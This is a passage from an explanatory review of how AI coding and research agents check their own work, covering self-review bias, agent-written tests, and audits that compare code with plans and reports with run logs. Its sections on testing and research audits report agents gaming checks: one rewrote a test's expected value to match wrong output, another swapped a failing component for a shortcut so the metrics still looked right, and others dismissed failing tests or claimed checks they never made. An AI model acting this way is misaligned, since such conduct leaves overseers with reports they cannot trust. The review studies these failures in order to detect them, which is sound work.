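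In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models specifically for this skill. They ran millions of programs while recording how the variables changed, and had a language model turn the records into step-by-step explanations in plain English. After training on these explanations, the models practised predicting outputs, with a reward of +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The training also included writing solutions to programming contest problems.

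After training, CWM, an open model from Meta, correctly predicted the output of its own contest solutions 80% of the time on one set of problems, up from 58%, and 87% on another, up from 69%. Training can therefore improve a language model's ability to tell what its own code does.

Maimon and colleagues then built a loop in which the model writes a solution, simulates it on the example tests from the problem statement, and decides whether to submit or revise. The simulation runs in a separate prompt that leaves out the expected output, so the model can't copy the answer. On the first set of problems, the results on hidden tests were:

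| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| CWM trained only to solve problems | 60.8% |
| Loop with simulated execution | 63.2% |
| Loop with real execution | 65.3% |

The loop turned 10.4% of the attempts from wrong to right and 5.0% from right to wrong. Qwen3-32B solves 44.7% of these problems in one attempt, but without the special training, using the loop lowered its score by 10.6 points.

Over a third of the final submissions were still wrong. Real execution would have raised the pass rate by only about two points, so better simulation could not fix the rest. With simulation, 82.5% of the submissions passed the example tests but only 63.2% passed the hidden ones, so the examples could not reveal many of the remaining errors.

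An agent that runs its code already has a real log and gains little from simulating one. Simulation might still help with faults that the log does not show. For example, tracing the variable `fixed` through the spelling program would show that nothing uses it. But Maimon and colleagues tested only single-file contest problems, so this remains a guess for research code.

### Same conversation, fresh context or different model

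Asking for a verdict in the same conversation is easy, and it takes little extra computation because the system can reuse what it computed on earlier turns. But this arrangement is also the most exposed to self-attribution bias, and asking twice seems to make the problem worse.

For *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of which were code, and had the same model review them. A review in the original session found 28% of the errors, and a review in a fresh session found 27%. The fresh review raised fewer false alarms, but its overall score was not significantly better. A second review in the original session, with the first still in context, did significantly worse than the fresh one.

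Song originally reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions, then withdrew most of that claim after finding that the advantage over a single same-session review came from the first of three runs and that another run had unverifiable records. The design may hide some of the benefit of a fresh context, because Song planted the errors after the model had finished. The model was therefore not defending its own mistakes, on which self-attribution bias is strongest.

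Reviewing code in a fresh context is still the best default. Khullar and colleagues give good evidence that it removes a bias, and it takes one extra call. The reviewer should be given the plan without the conversation. Song's fresh reviewer saw only the finished work, which is enough to find a bug or a contradiction but not to judge whether the code follows a plan.

The original conversation may still be a good place to repair the code. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, showed models specific edits to text they had just written. A program had already confirmed that each edit fixed a violated instruction. The models rejected 15% of these edits, while models from other families seeing the text for the first time rejected 20%, a difference within the noise. The evidence is weak because the study used only 85 drafts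 and mid-tier models and did not test code, but it suggests that models are willing to accept a concrete correction even if they are poor at finding the fault unprompted.

Switching to a different model for the review may not help by itself. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment in which GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the same 30 pieces of work. A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than a fresh review by Claude, and one by the small Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better. The benefit came from combining reviewers, because different models found partly different errors. One fresh review by Claude plus one by another model found 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two fresh reviews by Claude.

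That gain may come more from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer than from using a different model, since the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4. Different models also miss some of the same errors. Gu and colleagues found that one model's counterfeits were about equally hard for the others to detect. If the budget allows two reviews, it is reasonable to get one from each of two strong models, but the mixed pair in Song's experiment still missed 43% of the errors.

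## Letting the model test its own code

A model that runs its program can see what the program does on the inputs it tries, instead of having to predict it. Most coding agents now write small tests, run them, fix whatever fails and submit the code once the tests pass. This process clearly improves the code, but it is much less clear that passing the tests is good evidence that the finished code is correct.

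### What running the code buys

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, measured the benefit on finite element programs. Engineers use the finite element method to calculate how solid objects bend, stretch or vibrate, by dividing an object into small pieces and solving equations for all of them together. These programs are a good test case for research code because a wrong one can run smoothly and print believable numbers. The 17 tasks range from updating the stress in a one-dimensional material to simulating the motion of a three-dimensional solid. Each task came with a detailed specification, and the study checked the programs against hidden reference results.

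Six models attempted every task five times in each of three settings. In the single-pass setting, the model wrote the program in one reply and could not run anything. In SimpleAgent, a minimal harness made for the study, the model could either run Python code or submit, and the harness accepted a submission only if the latest run had ended with exit code 0. OpenHands, a general-purpose open-source harness, also offered file editing, a command line, web browsing and helper agents.

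| | Correct, single pass | Correct, SimpleAgent | Pass@3, single pass | Pass@3, SimpleAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 85.9% | 90.6% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 75.3% | 84.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 57.6% | 70.6% | 80.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 72.9% | 81.8% | 85.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 60.0% | 71.2% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 65.9% | 49.4% | 80.0% |

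With SimpleAgent, the share of correct programs rose for all six models, as did pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts is right. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest model without execution, doubled its share of correct programs. On one task, the vibration of an elastic bar, the model went from zero correct programs in five attempts to five.

Consistency improved less evenly. Pass^3, the chance that all three attempts are right, rose for four of the six models. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it stayed at about 38% while Pass@3 rose by ten points, so running code made Luna more likely to succeed at least once but no more likely to succeed all three times. Some results got worse. Luna solved one three-dimensional task in all five single-pass attempts but never with OpenHands, although it finished and submitted a program every time.

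### How many submissions are still wrong

These agents decide for themselves when to submit, so a submission amounts to an approval. Hamdi and colleagues do not give the error share among submissions, but it follows from their counts. Each harness had 6 × 17 × 5 = 510 runs:

| | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 510 | 510 |
| Stopped by a token or time limit | 9 | 83 |
| Ended without a submission | 0 | 2 |
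| Submitted | 501 | 425 |
| Submitted and wrong | 146 | 103 |
| Error share among submissions | 146/501 = 29% | 103/425 = 24% |

In the single-pass setting, 209 of the same models' 510 programs (41%) were wrong. Execution reduced this share, but 27% of the programs that agents submitted across the two harnesses were still wrong.

OpenHands' lower error share doesn't mean that its agents tested more carefully. The limits stopped many of its runs before they could submit anything, and some of the unsubmitted programs would probably have been wrong. OpenHands delivered fewer correct programs than SimpleAgent (322 versus 355). Its agents also had internet access, and some downloaded material from the public repository of an earlier version of the benchmark.

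The error share depends more on the model than on the harness. The same subtraction, pooled across both harnesses, gives 12% for Claude Opus 5 (19 of 164 submissions) and 41% for GPT-5.6 Luna (68 of 165).

### How the agents' tests failed

All 249 wrong submissions came after some form of checking. To find out why the checks failed, Hamdi and colleagues read more than 20 of the runs, drew up six categories of failure, and had three language models label all 249 submissions. Each model received the agent's actions, the reference program and the hidden results. Their labels matched fully in only 104 cases, and a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, determined the labels for the other 145, so the percentages below are approximate. They add up to more than 100 because one submission can have several faults.

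The most common fault, found in 73.1% of wrong submissions, was that the tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for three-dimensional solids only on a cube lined up with the axes. The program passed that test but failed on a distorted mesh, where the pieces of the solid are not neat boxes.

Agents relied on generic consistency checks almost as often, in 70.3% of cases. These checks test for a property that all right answers have, but many wrong answers have it too. On the same task, GLM-5.2 confirmed that its stiffness matrix (the table of numbers relating forces to displacements) was symmetric, that moving the whole object rigidly produced the right response, and that a scaling factor was right for a unit cube. It treated these checks as proof that the formulation was correct, but its program also failed on the distorted mesh. More than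 half of the wrong submissions had both faults.

The spelling experiment shows how easily this happens. An agent might test that the corrector turns "recieve" into "receive", that a search returns documents, and that accuracy is between 0 and 1. All three tests would pass, because the corrector and the search engine both work. The fault is in the connection between them, which none of the tests covers.

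Coverage seems to be a general weakness. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) gave agents a written specification and asked for a full set of tests, then ran the tests on a correct program and on mutants, copies of it with planted faults. On average, 88% of the tests were valid, meaning the correct program passed them. But the best agent's tests caught 55% of the mutants, and four of the six agents stayed below 40%. The agents understood the specifications fairly well, since the programs they wrote from those specifications passed up to 93% of the reference tests. But their test suites were often too small and missed the combinations of inputs that would have exposed a fault.

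In 28.5% of the wrong finite element submissions, the program and its tests contained the same error. For example, in a task about metal that hardens as it deforms, Kimi K3 used the wrong definition of a material parameter both in the program and to calculate the tests' expected results. The tests passed, but four of the five hidden checks failed. More tests based on the same definition would not have caught the error, because their expected results would also have been wrong.

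In 12.0% of cases, the agent worked around a failing test instead of fixing the program. In a related task, Kimi K3 wrote a correct expected value for a stress. When its program gave a different value, Kimi K3 replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the program's wrong output. This is worse than having no test, because the agent removed the evidence of an error it had found.

Agents also dismiss failing tests without editing them. In the feature-building benchmark by Wang and colleagues, 367 stages ended with the agent's last test failing. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. Running the same test on the original code is an easy way to check this, but the agents did so in only 23 of those cases. Some of the dismissals may well have been right, since 45% of the stages that ended on a failing test passed the hidden tests for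 the new behaviour. A harness could run the comparison automatically so that the agent wouldn't have to guess.

In 15 of the wrong submissions (6.0%), the agent changed the program after testing it and did not test it again. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna rewrote the part that accumulates permanent deformation after its tests had passed, and the new version produced a negative total, which is physically impossible. Fourteen of the 15 cases came from SimpleAgent, whose rule about exit codes applies to the last code the agent ran, even if the agent submits different code. This is the easiest of the six faults to prevent, because the harness can save the exact version that passed and accept only that one.

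The last category, at 4.4%, was assertions too loose to fail. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a condition is false. Luna once set a tolerance larger than the displacement it was measuring, so a program that always returned zero would have passed the assertion. Its submitted program failed all six hidden checks.

These percentages describe only wrong submissions. Nobody labelled the tests behind the 677 correct ones, and many of the agents that wrote those may also have tested only a cube. The labels are useful for improving tests, but they can't show that agents with narrow tests are more likely to be wrong than agents with broad ones.

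### A passing test is weak evidence at the end of a run

To see whether testing separates right work from wrong, one has to look at both. Park (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, did this for 3,600 attempts at difficult command-line tasks. The attempts cover 45 tasks, with ten combinations of model, harness and settings and eight tries each. The last column of this table adds the likelihood ratio for each signal from the agent:

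| | Passing attempts | Failing attempts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ran a check | 76.4% | 76.8% | 0.99 |
| Agent asserted success | 80.6% | 84.3% | 0.96 |
| Agent hedged or flagged a gap | 7.1% | 3.7% | 1.9 |

Knowing that the agent ran a check doesn't help predict whether its code is right here, and a claim of success very slightly lowers the chance that it is. If one attempt in six is right, the claim lowers that chance from 16.7% to 16.1%. Surprisingly, an agent that admits to a gap is more likely to have passed.

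These numbers may not represent coding agents in general. Park works for Turing, which builds training and evaluation data for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in showing that agents need better data. Turing also picked the 45 tasks because they were the hardest in its set, so they are likely to contain the kinds of traps that agents' own tests miss. The first row also records only whether the agent ran a check, not whether the check passed.

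Pooling ten configurations can distort the ratios too. Suppose a strong model passes 40% of its attempts and hedges in 10% of them, while a weak one passes 10% and hedges in 2%, and each hedges equally often whether it passes or fails. If equal numbers of their attempts are pooled, hedges appear in 8.4% of passing attempts and 5.2% of failing ones. Hedging would then seem to predict success, although it doesn't for either model. Pooling could hide a real signal in the same way. Park reports that a configuration's ability had little to do with how often it recognised its failures, which makes this explanation less likely, but only separate figures for each configuration would settle it.

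Self-testing looks much better earlier in a run. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on an earlier version of the same benchmark. They used language models to find the first point in each run at which the agent had a complete draft. They then rebuilt the computer's state at that point and ran the official grader on it, which showed whether the draft was correct before the agent began checking it.

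The agents checked 99.5% of their drafts. They found an error in 61% of the wrong drafts and passed 90% of the right ones, so the likelihood ratio of a pass was about 0.90/0.39 = 2.3. A pass was informative but not enough to rely on, since only 52% of the drafts that passed were right. A failed check was far more reliable, since 93% of the drafts in which the agents found an error were wrong.

A likelihood ratio of 2.3 for drafts is compatible with ratios near 1 for finished work, because the agent repairs many of the errors that its tests expose. About half of the repairs in Luo and colleagues' runs succeeded, and accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points from first draft to final version. The errors that the tests could not expose remain, and the tests pass on those programs just as they do on correct ones. After the repairs, the agent's test results therefore carry little information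 about whether a program is correct. The likelihood ratio of 1.1 in FeatureArc, also measured on finished stages, fits this account.

An agent's tests can be very useful for improving a program even when they are nearly useless for certifying it. A final message that all tests pass should therefore add little to a reader's confidence in the agent's work.

Training can make a model better at checking and repairing its code. Luo and colleagues let a small model write a draft, had a stronger model take over to check and fix it, and trained the small model only on the stronger model's part. For Qwen3.5-27B, this raised success from 46% to 63%. Training on complete runs by the stronger model, with the same tasks and number of examples, reached only 55%. A plausible reason is that a model needs to practise fixing its own errors, and the stronger model's drafts contain different ones. But part of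 the gain came from better first drafts, and the reported results do not show whether a pass became more trustworthy.

### Writing more tests

If self-written tests are too narrow, one remedy is to ask for more. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents fixing 500 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people have screened for faulty tasks.

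Across models, test writing and success hardly go together. GPT-5.2 created a new test file for 2.4% of the bugs and fixed 71.8% of them. Kimi K2 Thinking created test files for 97.6% and fixed 63.4%. These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions, telling two models to write new test files and two others not to:

| | Instruction | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after |
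|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no tests | 300 | 291 |

The models followed the instructions at least in part. GPT-5.2 started writing test files for 93% of the bugs, and Kimi stopped writing them for 68%. None of the changes in the number of bugs fixed is statistically significant. Token use changed much more, with Kimi using 49% fewer input tokens when told not to write tests.

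This doesn't prove that tests are useless. Both models that stopped writing them did slightly worse, and for Kimi the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Each model ran only once under each instruction, and some comparisons used slightly different versions of the harness. More importantly, the instructions concerned new test files, so an agent told not to create any could still run the project's existing tests or try out a few lines of code. Hamdi and colleagues studied a much bigger change, comparing running code with not running it at all, and found a clear benefit.

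More test files may also not help because they often print values instead of checking them. In all five models that wrote enough files to analyse, lines that print a value outnumbered assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 such lines and 5 assertions for each bug it fixed. An assertion fails automatically when a value is wrong, but a printed value exposes an error only if the model detects it, so much of this testing depends on the model rereading its own output. Printing is a sensible way to explore unfamiliar code, but it should not count as a passed test.

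### One reading of the task

Many of these failures occur because the agent writes both the program and its tests from the same understanding of the task. A good test will catch a slip that makes the program depart from that understanding, but if the understanding itself is wrong, the tests will contain the same error and the incorrect program will pass them.

Park attributes 38% of the failures on the hard command-line tasks to misreading the problem. In one, the agent had to flag certain medical events in a clinical trial. It used the right rule for deciding which events counted but applied it to the wrong group of patients, then checked the flags against its own understanding of the rules. In another failure, the agent had to make a program's output the same however the work was scheduled. It ran the program 100 times and correctly found that the results were identical, but every run assigned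 the work in the same way, so the test didn't show whether a different schedule would change the output.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, show that a model's tests are not independent of its code. They collected short, subtly faulty Python programs written by five models, then asked the same models to write tests. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written in the same conversation, after the faulty program, detected 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation with only the task description.

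Neither the number of tests nor their coverage explains the extra detections. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests when prompted to question its own test suite, but it still found fewer faults when it could see the faulty code than when it had only the task description. Nearly all the test suites ran more than 90% of the lines of code.

The most likely explanation is that the model wrote more wrong expected answers when it could see the code. Tests written from the task alone often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than tests written with the code visible, yet they detected more faults. A test can trigger a fault and still pass if the model has recorded the faulty output as the expected answer. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't grade the expected answers directly, so this is an inference, but it fits another of their results. When the model could see the code, adding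 the task description raised detection by only about two percentage points, which suggests that the model took its idea of correct behaviour mostly from the code.

An agent can therefore at least avoid copying expected answers from its own program if it writes its tests first, or in a fresh conversation that contains the specification but not the code. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TDD-Agent*, built a harness in which the model writes tests before the function, then revises both as it runs them. When the tests pass, the harness suggests making them stricter. On 455 functions missing from real projects, GPT-5-mini got 61% right in an ordinary harness and 78% in this one, while DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 84% to 91%. The two harnesses also gave the models different tools, so writing tests first may not account for all of the improvement. DeepSeek, which rarely stopped the first time its tests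 passed, gained the most from further rounds.

Writing the tests first does not solve the whole problem. Even when the models in Konstantinou and colleagues' study wrote tests from the task alone, they missed three quarters of the faults. The detection rate is low partly because, for each task, the researchers chose the faulty program that the fewest reference tests could catch. But even in a fresh conversation, a model can still misread a sentence in the task the same way it did when it wrote the code.

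An agent can write a test for every requirement and still get the expected result wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, although the code was wrong. The specifications usually established the correct behaviour. In 34 stages, a specification the agent had received explicitly stated the behaviour that failed first, and in 12 more that behaviour followed from the specifications. In the other 14, it depended on conventions in the existing code.

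Agents can also approve failed work without misreading the task. In 22% of the failures that Park analysed, the result missed a numerical target, and agents were most likely to approve these failures. One agent checked that its forecast had 2,400 rows, no missing values and sensible levels, but it never calculated the forecast's error, for which the task set a limit. Listing every number in the task beside its measured value would have exposed the omission without any deeper understanding of the problem.

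Having a model other than the author write the tests does not by itself make them good either. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten recent models pairs of programs without naming the author. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect program, written by the same author for the same request. The reviewing model's tests passed the correct program and failed the incorrect one in only 4% to 19% of pairs, depending on the model. In the finite element study, however, the best results came from using two agents, one to write the program and another to test it without seeing the source code.

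Writing a good test and deciding what to test are also different skills. Hamdi and colleagues asked models to write tests for behaviours that the prompt named and described. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third of 15 models, with 74% of its tests accepting the correct program and rejecting the faulty ones. When Luna worked as an agent and had to choose what to test, the judges found inadequate coverage in 59 of its 68 wrong submissions. A person may therefore help more by listing the behaviours to test before the agent starts than by telling it to test thoroughly.

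## Checking that the code carries out the planned experiment

Testing a program against a list of behaviours works when somebody knows how the finished program should behave. Usually nobody knows what the main result of an experiment should be, so someone has to compare the code with the plan. In the spelling program, the code included most of the plan, but one wrong variable name kept the corrector from affecting the result.

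A score can look right even when the central part of the method is missing. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce 30 classic experiments. One involved a system that finds relevant documents and generates an answer from them. When the generator failed to compile, the agent replaced it with a lookup of exactly matching strings, and the metrics still came out as expected. Agents got 93% of the runs to execute, but only 13 of the 30 passed all of the study's checks for shortcuts, such as this replacement, smaller datasets and unfinished comparisons.

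### The CodeScientist audit

Jansen and colleagues ran CodeScientist on 50 ideas, five times each, for a total of 250 runs. The system flagged 19 ideas as discoveries because at least one of the five runs had given an interesting result. Three outside researchers who had published in the field then read the generated papers, without the code, and rated their soundness and novelty. Thirteen of the 19 passed with at least two of the three reviewers. Finally, one of the paper's authors read the code and logs, reran the experiments with more samples, and rejected 7 of the 13, which left 6.

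The paper's running text sorts the rejected discoveries into categories that add up to only 12. Its full list has 13, and the internal reviewer's comments there give these reasons:

| Reason | Failed outside review | Passed outside review, then rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Effect disappeared with more samples | 0 | 3 |
| Baseline too simple | 3 | 1 |
| Agents never used the mechanism under test | 0 | 1 |
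| Hard-coding made the result a foregone conclusion | 1 | 0 |
| Agent partly hard-coded, partly a reinvented standard model | 0 | 1 |
| Benchmark too simple, few samples, unvalidated scoring | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear purpose | 1 | 0 |
| Too little detail to judge | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 7 |

Only one of the seven late rejections clearly involved code that did not carry out the planned experiment. It is the case from the opening section, in which an agent built a graph and then ignored it. The generated paper claimed that an agent that verifies its graph before using it outperforms one that does not. Two of the three outside reviewers considered this sound, and all three considered it novel. In the code, both agents picked their actions at random, so verification could not have caused any difference between their scores.

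Much of the experiment worked. The program extracted facts about the environment, built the graph and ran the verification step, which confirmed only about 80% of the extracted facts. The internal reviewer accepted this as a valid side result. Someone who checks only whether the program builds and verifies a graph will miss the fault, which is in the line that chooses an action.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested how well auditors detect four kinds of research faults in AI-written papers, such as reporting only the most favourable results. Auditors who had only the paper performed close to chance, and they did significantly better when they also had the logs and code. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a report described a cross-check of 44 items, but the executed code contained no such check. A model acting as judge still gave the report full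 marks.

The figure of 6 out of 19 is not the accuracy of CodeScientist's reflection step. That step approved 41% of the 250 runs, or about 100, and the system then picked out the ideas with interesting results. A bug or a lucky sample can make a result interesting, so the selected runs may well be worse than the other approved runs. On the other hand, some of the reasons for rejection, such as the lack of a good baseline in the plan, were outside the reflection step's task, which was to judge whether the program followed the plan. Nobody audited the remaining approved runs or the runs that the step rejected, so we can't calculate a false acceptance rate or an error share from the data.

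The six remaining results are also uncertain. Jansen and colleagues call them "candidate discoveries", partly because the reviewer may have missed other faults of the same kind.

### A parameter that stayed at 2

The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's automated research system, made a simpler mistake of this kind. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) had the original version, using GPT-4o, look for ways to make recommender systems use less energy. Coding errors kept five of its 12 experiments from running.

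One experiment that did run concerned cross-validation, a way to estimate a model's accuracy. The researcher splits the data into several parts, or folds, and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. More folds take more energy, so the idea was to choose the number of folds, *e*, while the program runs. The AI Scientist planned to try values of 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the program kept *e* at 2. It also never reran ordinary cross-validation for comparison. The new method appeared to perform better than the ordinary one. Beel and colleagues call this impossible, since by design the new method can only save energy.

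Anyone who had the plan could have found both faults quickly, because the plan had four values and the program used one. The AI Scientist's reviewing module recommended rejecting all seven of the system's papers, but it found none of the serious faults. Its rejections carried little information, since it also rejected four of five human-written papers that a conference had accepted.

In Sakana's newer system, described in *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes a contract for each idea before any coding starts. The contract contains a hypothesis that the experiment could refute, an ordered implementation plan and a rubric of things to verify. Another agent writes the code and collects evidence for each item in the rubric. After the search for a good program ends, the system creates ablations, which are copies of the winning program with one change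 each, and it can run them with several random seeds. If removing a component leaves the score unchanged, either the component does nothing useful or the program never used it.

A good rubric can also rule out a specific way of cheating. For a paper on training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard training method, researchers added an item that banned hidden use of automatic differentiation, the technique behind backpropagation. Without that item, an agent could have reached high accuracy with the method the experiment was supposed to replace.

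However, the design has a gap, because a program that fails part of the rubric still becomes the current best if it passes the evaluator's correctness check and gets a higher score. The researchers themselves also checked that the code matched the hypotheses before they submitted that paper to a conference.

### How often code and plan differ

The most direct estimate comes from *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which three coding agents each wrote 39 computer science papers. Two of the researchers inspected every paper together with its code and logs. They found that the experiments left out planned components in 13 of Kimi Code's papers (33%), 8 of Codex's (21%) and 7 of Claude Code's (18%).

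Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, audited code repositories from one automated research system. They set aside 92 of the 188 repositories, mostly because data or trained models were missing, and checked the other 96 by hand with the help of language models. In 28 of them (29%), the code did not match the report. They also reran the experiments:

| | Repositories | Code did not match the report |
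|---|---|---|
| Rerun gave the reported numbers | 33 | 8 (24%) |
| Rerun did not | 63 | 20 (32%) |

Getting the same numbers again is very weak evidence that the code does what the report describes, because a program that implements the wrong method will usually give the same wrong result twice. In one repository, a smaller reported error in estimating the effect of a treatment was credited to a particular technique, but the code used a different one.

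Only one repository in this audit had a fault like the one in the spelling program, where a component was present but had no effect. Ten repositories ran an algorithm substantially different from the one in the report, and seven leaked information from the test data into training or tuning. An auditor who looked only for components with no effect would miss most of these cases.

Results also differ widely between systems. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the method section with the code for 15 papers from each of five systems. The match rate ranged from 20% to 80% across four existing systems and was 93% (14 of 15 papers) for the researchers' own. The model counted only fundamentally different algorithms as mismatches, so it would have counted smaller departures as matches.

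Shen's and Meng's audits compare the code with the final report, which the agent may have written after the code. A mismatch can be fixed by changing either the code or the report. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), one agent audits the code against the paper, and a writing agent then corrects the method section. This makes the paper more accurate, but the planned experiment still hasn't been run. For the spelling program, the writing agent would have to explain that the second arm corrects each question and then discards the correction.

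Changing a plan is often sensible, and *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) doesn't count a documented change as a fault if the method description and conclusions change with it. But to check whether an agent did what it was asked, the auditor needs a copy of the plan from before coding began.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers and six days for each. They read all the code that the agents committed and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents also withdrew attractive claims when the results did not support them. However, the agents did not stick to their plans. One planned to compare three methods over about two days, but stopped exploring after five hours, when it had some positive results with the first. Two runs are too few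 to estimate a rate, but they show that an agent can represent its experiments honestly in code and still leave out much of its plan.

### Letting a model compare the two

Checking a 500-line program against a plan is slow, which is one reason to give the job to a model. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) tested 22 models on 92 real mismatches between published papers and their code. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of them.

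A model's report of a mismatch between the paper and the code was much more reliable than its failure to report one. The researchers checked by hand the mismatches that three of the models reported for 20 papers. GPT-5 was right about 66 and wrong about 9, but it found only 51% of the 129 mismatches known after this check. The models were best at noticing when the code lacked a step from the paper, and worst at noticing when it did something important that the paper didn't mention. They also did worse on longer inputs.

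How the model goes about the comparison makes a big difference. Shen and colleagues gave the same model, GPT-5.4, to an ordinary coding agent (Codex) and to ReAgent, an auditing system they had built. The published accuracy and recall imply these counts:

| | Matching repositories approved | Mismatched repositories approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21 of 68 | 9 of 28 | 0.96 |
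| ReAgent | 52 of 68 | 5 of 28 | 4.3 |

An approval from Codex was uninformative here, because Codex approved matching and mismatched repositories about equally often. It also raised far more false alarms than GPT-5 did in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's test, but here one mistaken finding was enough to flag a whole repository. ReAgent turns the report into a list of claims about methods, data, settings and results, then looks for the code behind each claim. This probably explains much of its advantage, although 5 of its 57 approvals were wrong.

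Ordinary software can do some of the checking, but it can miss a fault if it checks the wrong property. In the system by Yu, Xu and colleagues, a contract lists the components that the program must contain, and software confirms that they are in the code. The software also checks whether the program's functions call one another as they do in a reference version. The spelling program could pass both checks despite mishandling the corrector's output, because it contains the corrector and calls it at the right moment.

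### Auditing the spelling program

An auditor can find such faults by listing the elements of the plan, identifying the line that implements each one, disabling the component under test, and rerunning the experiment with more samples.

The list needs some care. If it has a single entry such as "use a spelling corrector", the auditor will find the call to `correct` and tick it off. It's better to write down what each step receives and where its output goes. For the second arm of the spelling experiment, the result might look like this:

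| Element of the plan | Line in the program | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 200 questions at random | `batch = sample(questions, 200)` | yes |
| Correct each question | `fixed = correct(question)` | yes |
| Search with the corrected question | `results = search(question)` | no, uses the original |
| Count how often the right document comes first | `hits += results[0] == answer` | yes |

The third row shows the fault. Many code editors would also have flagged `fixed` as an unused variable. But that warning would not have appeared if the program had compared `fixed` with `question` to count how many spellings changed.

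The same list works for the real cases. The graph agent's list would include "choose an action using the graph", but the matching line of code chooses an action at random. The cross-validation plan would have one row for each of the four values, and three of those rows would have no matching code. In the document system, the row for the generator would point to code that looks up a string.

The auditor should then work back from the program to the plan, identifying which element of the plan each part of the program serves. This can uncover things that are not in the plan, such as made-up data or a line that lets the program see the test answers. Disabling a component may not reveal leaked answers, because the score can also fall when the component's benefit came from the leak.

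For the third step, suppose the auditor overlooked the wrong variable. The auditor can disable the corrector in two ways. One is to make it return every question unchanged. If the score stays the same, the program may not be using the corrector, or the corrector may work but not help. The other is to make it return gibberish, as in the opening section, which should make the score collapse if the program uses the corrector at all.

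Because gibberish should have such a large effect, ten questions are enough for this test, and it could run during the pilot. But both runs must use the same questions. If the program draws a new sample each time, the score might move from 0.64 to 0.60 by chance, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the corrector matters. Programs with other sources of randomness, like the graph agent, need fixed random seeds or many repetitions.

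The last step is to rerun the experiment with more samples. CodeScientist's internal reviewer caught three false discoveries this way. With 5,000 questions per arm instead of 200, chance typically moves the gap between the two scores by about one percentage point instead of five, so a real improvement of three points would stand out.

This rerun should come after the other checks. The faulty program searches with the original questions in both arms, so with 5,000 questions per arm the gap would probably shrink to about zero. A researcher who had skipped the earlier checks would then conclude, with some confidence, that spelling correction does not help, although the program never tested it. Using the same questions in both arms would have made the fault easier to see, because they would have returned identical results for every question.

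These steps can't fix a poor plan, because a program can faithfully carry out a comparison with a useless baseline. Four of the 13 rejected CodeScientist discoveries had a baseline that was too simple.

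## Checking the model's report against the record of the run

Even when a program carries out its plan, the model's report on it can be false. The model may be drawing on dozens of runs, some of which crashed, and it can mix them up or overstate their results. A report is in one respect easier to check than an experiment, because the auditor only needs to know what happened during the runs, which a good harness records.

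Four faults are worth telling apart. In the spelling experiment they might look like this:

| Fault | What the agent writes | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| A number that no run produced | "Accuracy with the corrector was 0.71." | No score of 0.71 |
| A real number attached to the wrong run | "On 200 questions, accuracy was 0.66." | 0.66 comes from a pilot with 50 questions |
| A failure left out | "Accuracy with the corrector was 0.64." | The search timed out on 30 questions, and the program dropped them from the score |
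| A check claimed but never made | "Three random seeds gave the same result." | One run with one seed |

An auditor can catch an invented number, a misattributed number or an imaginary check by looking for the run that supports each statement in the report. An omitted failure leaves no statement to check, so the auditor has to list the failures in the record and see whether the report mentions them.

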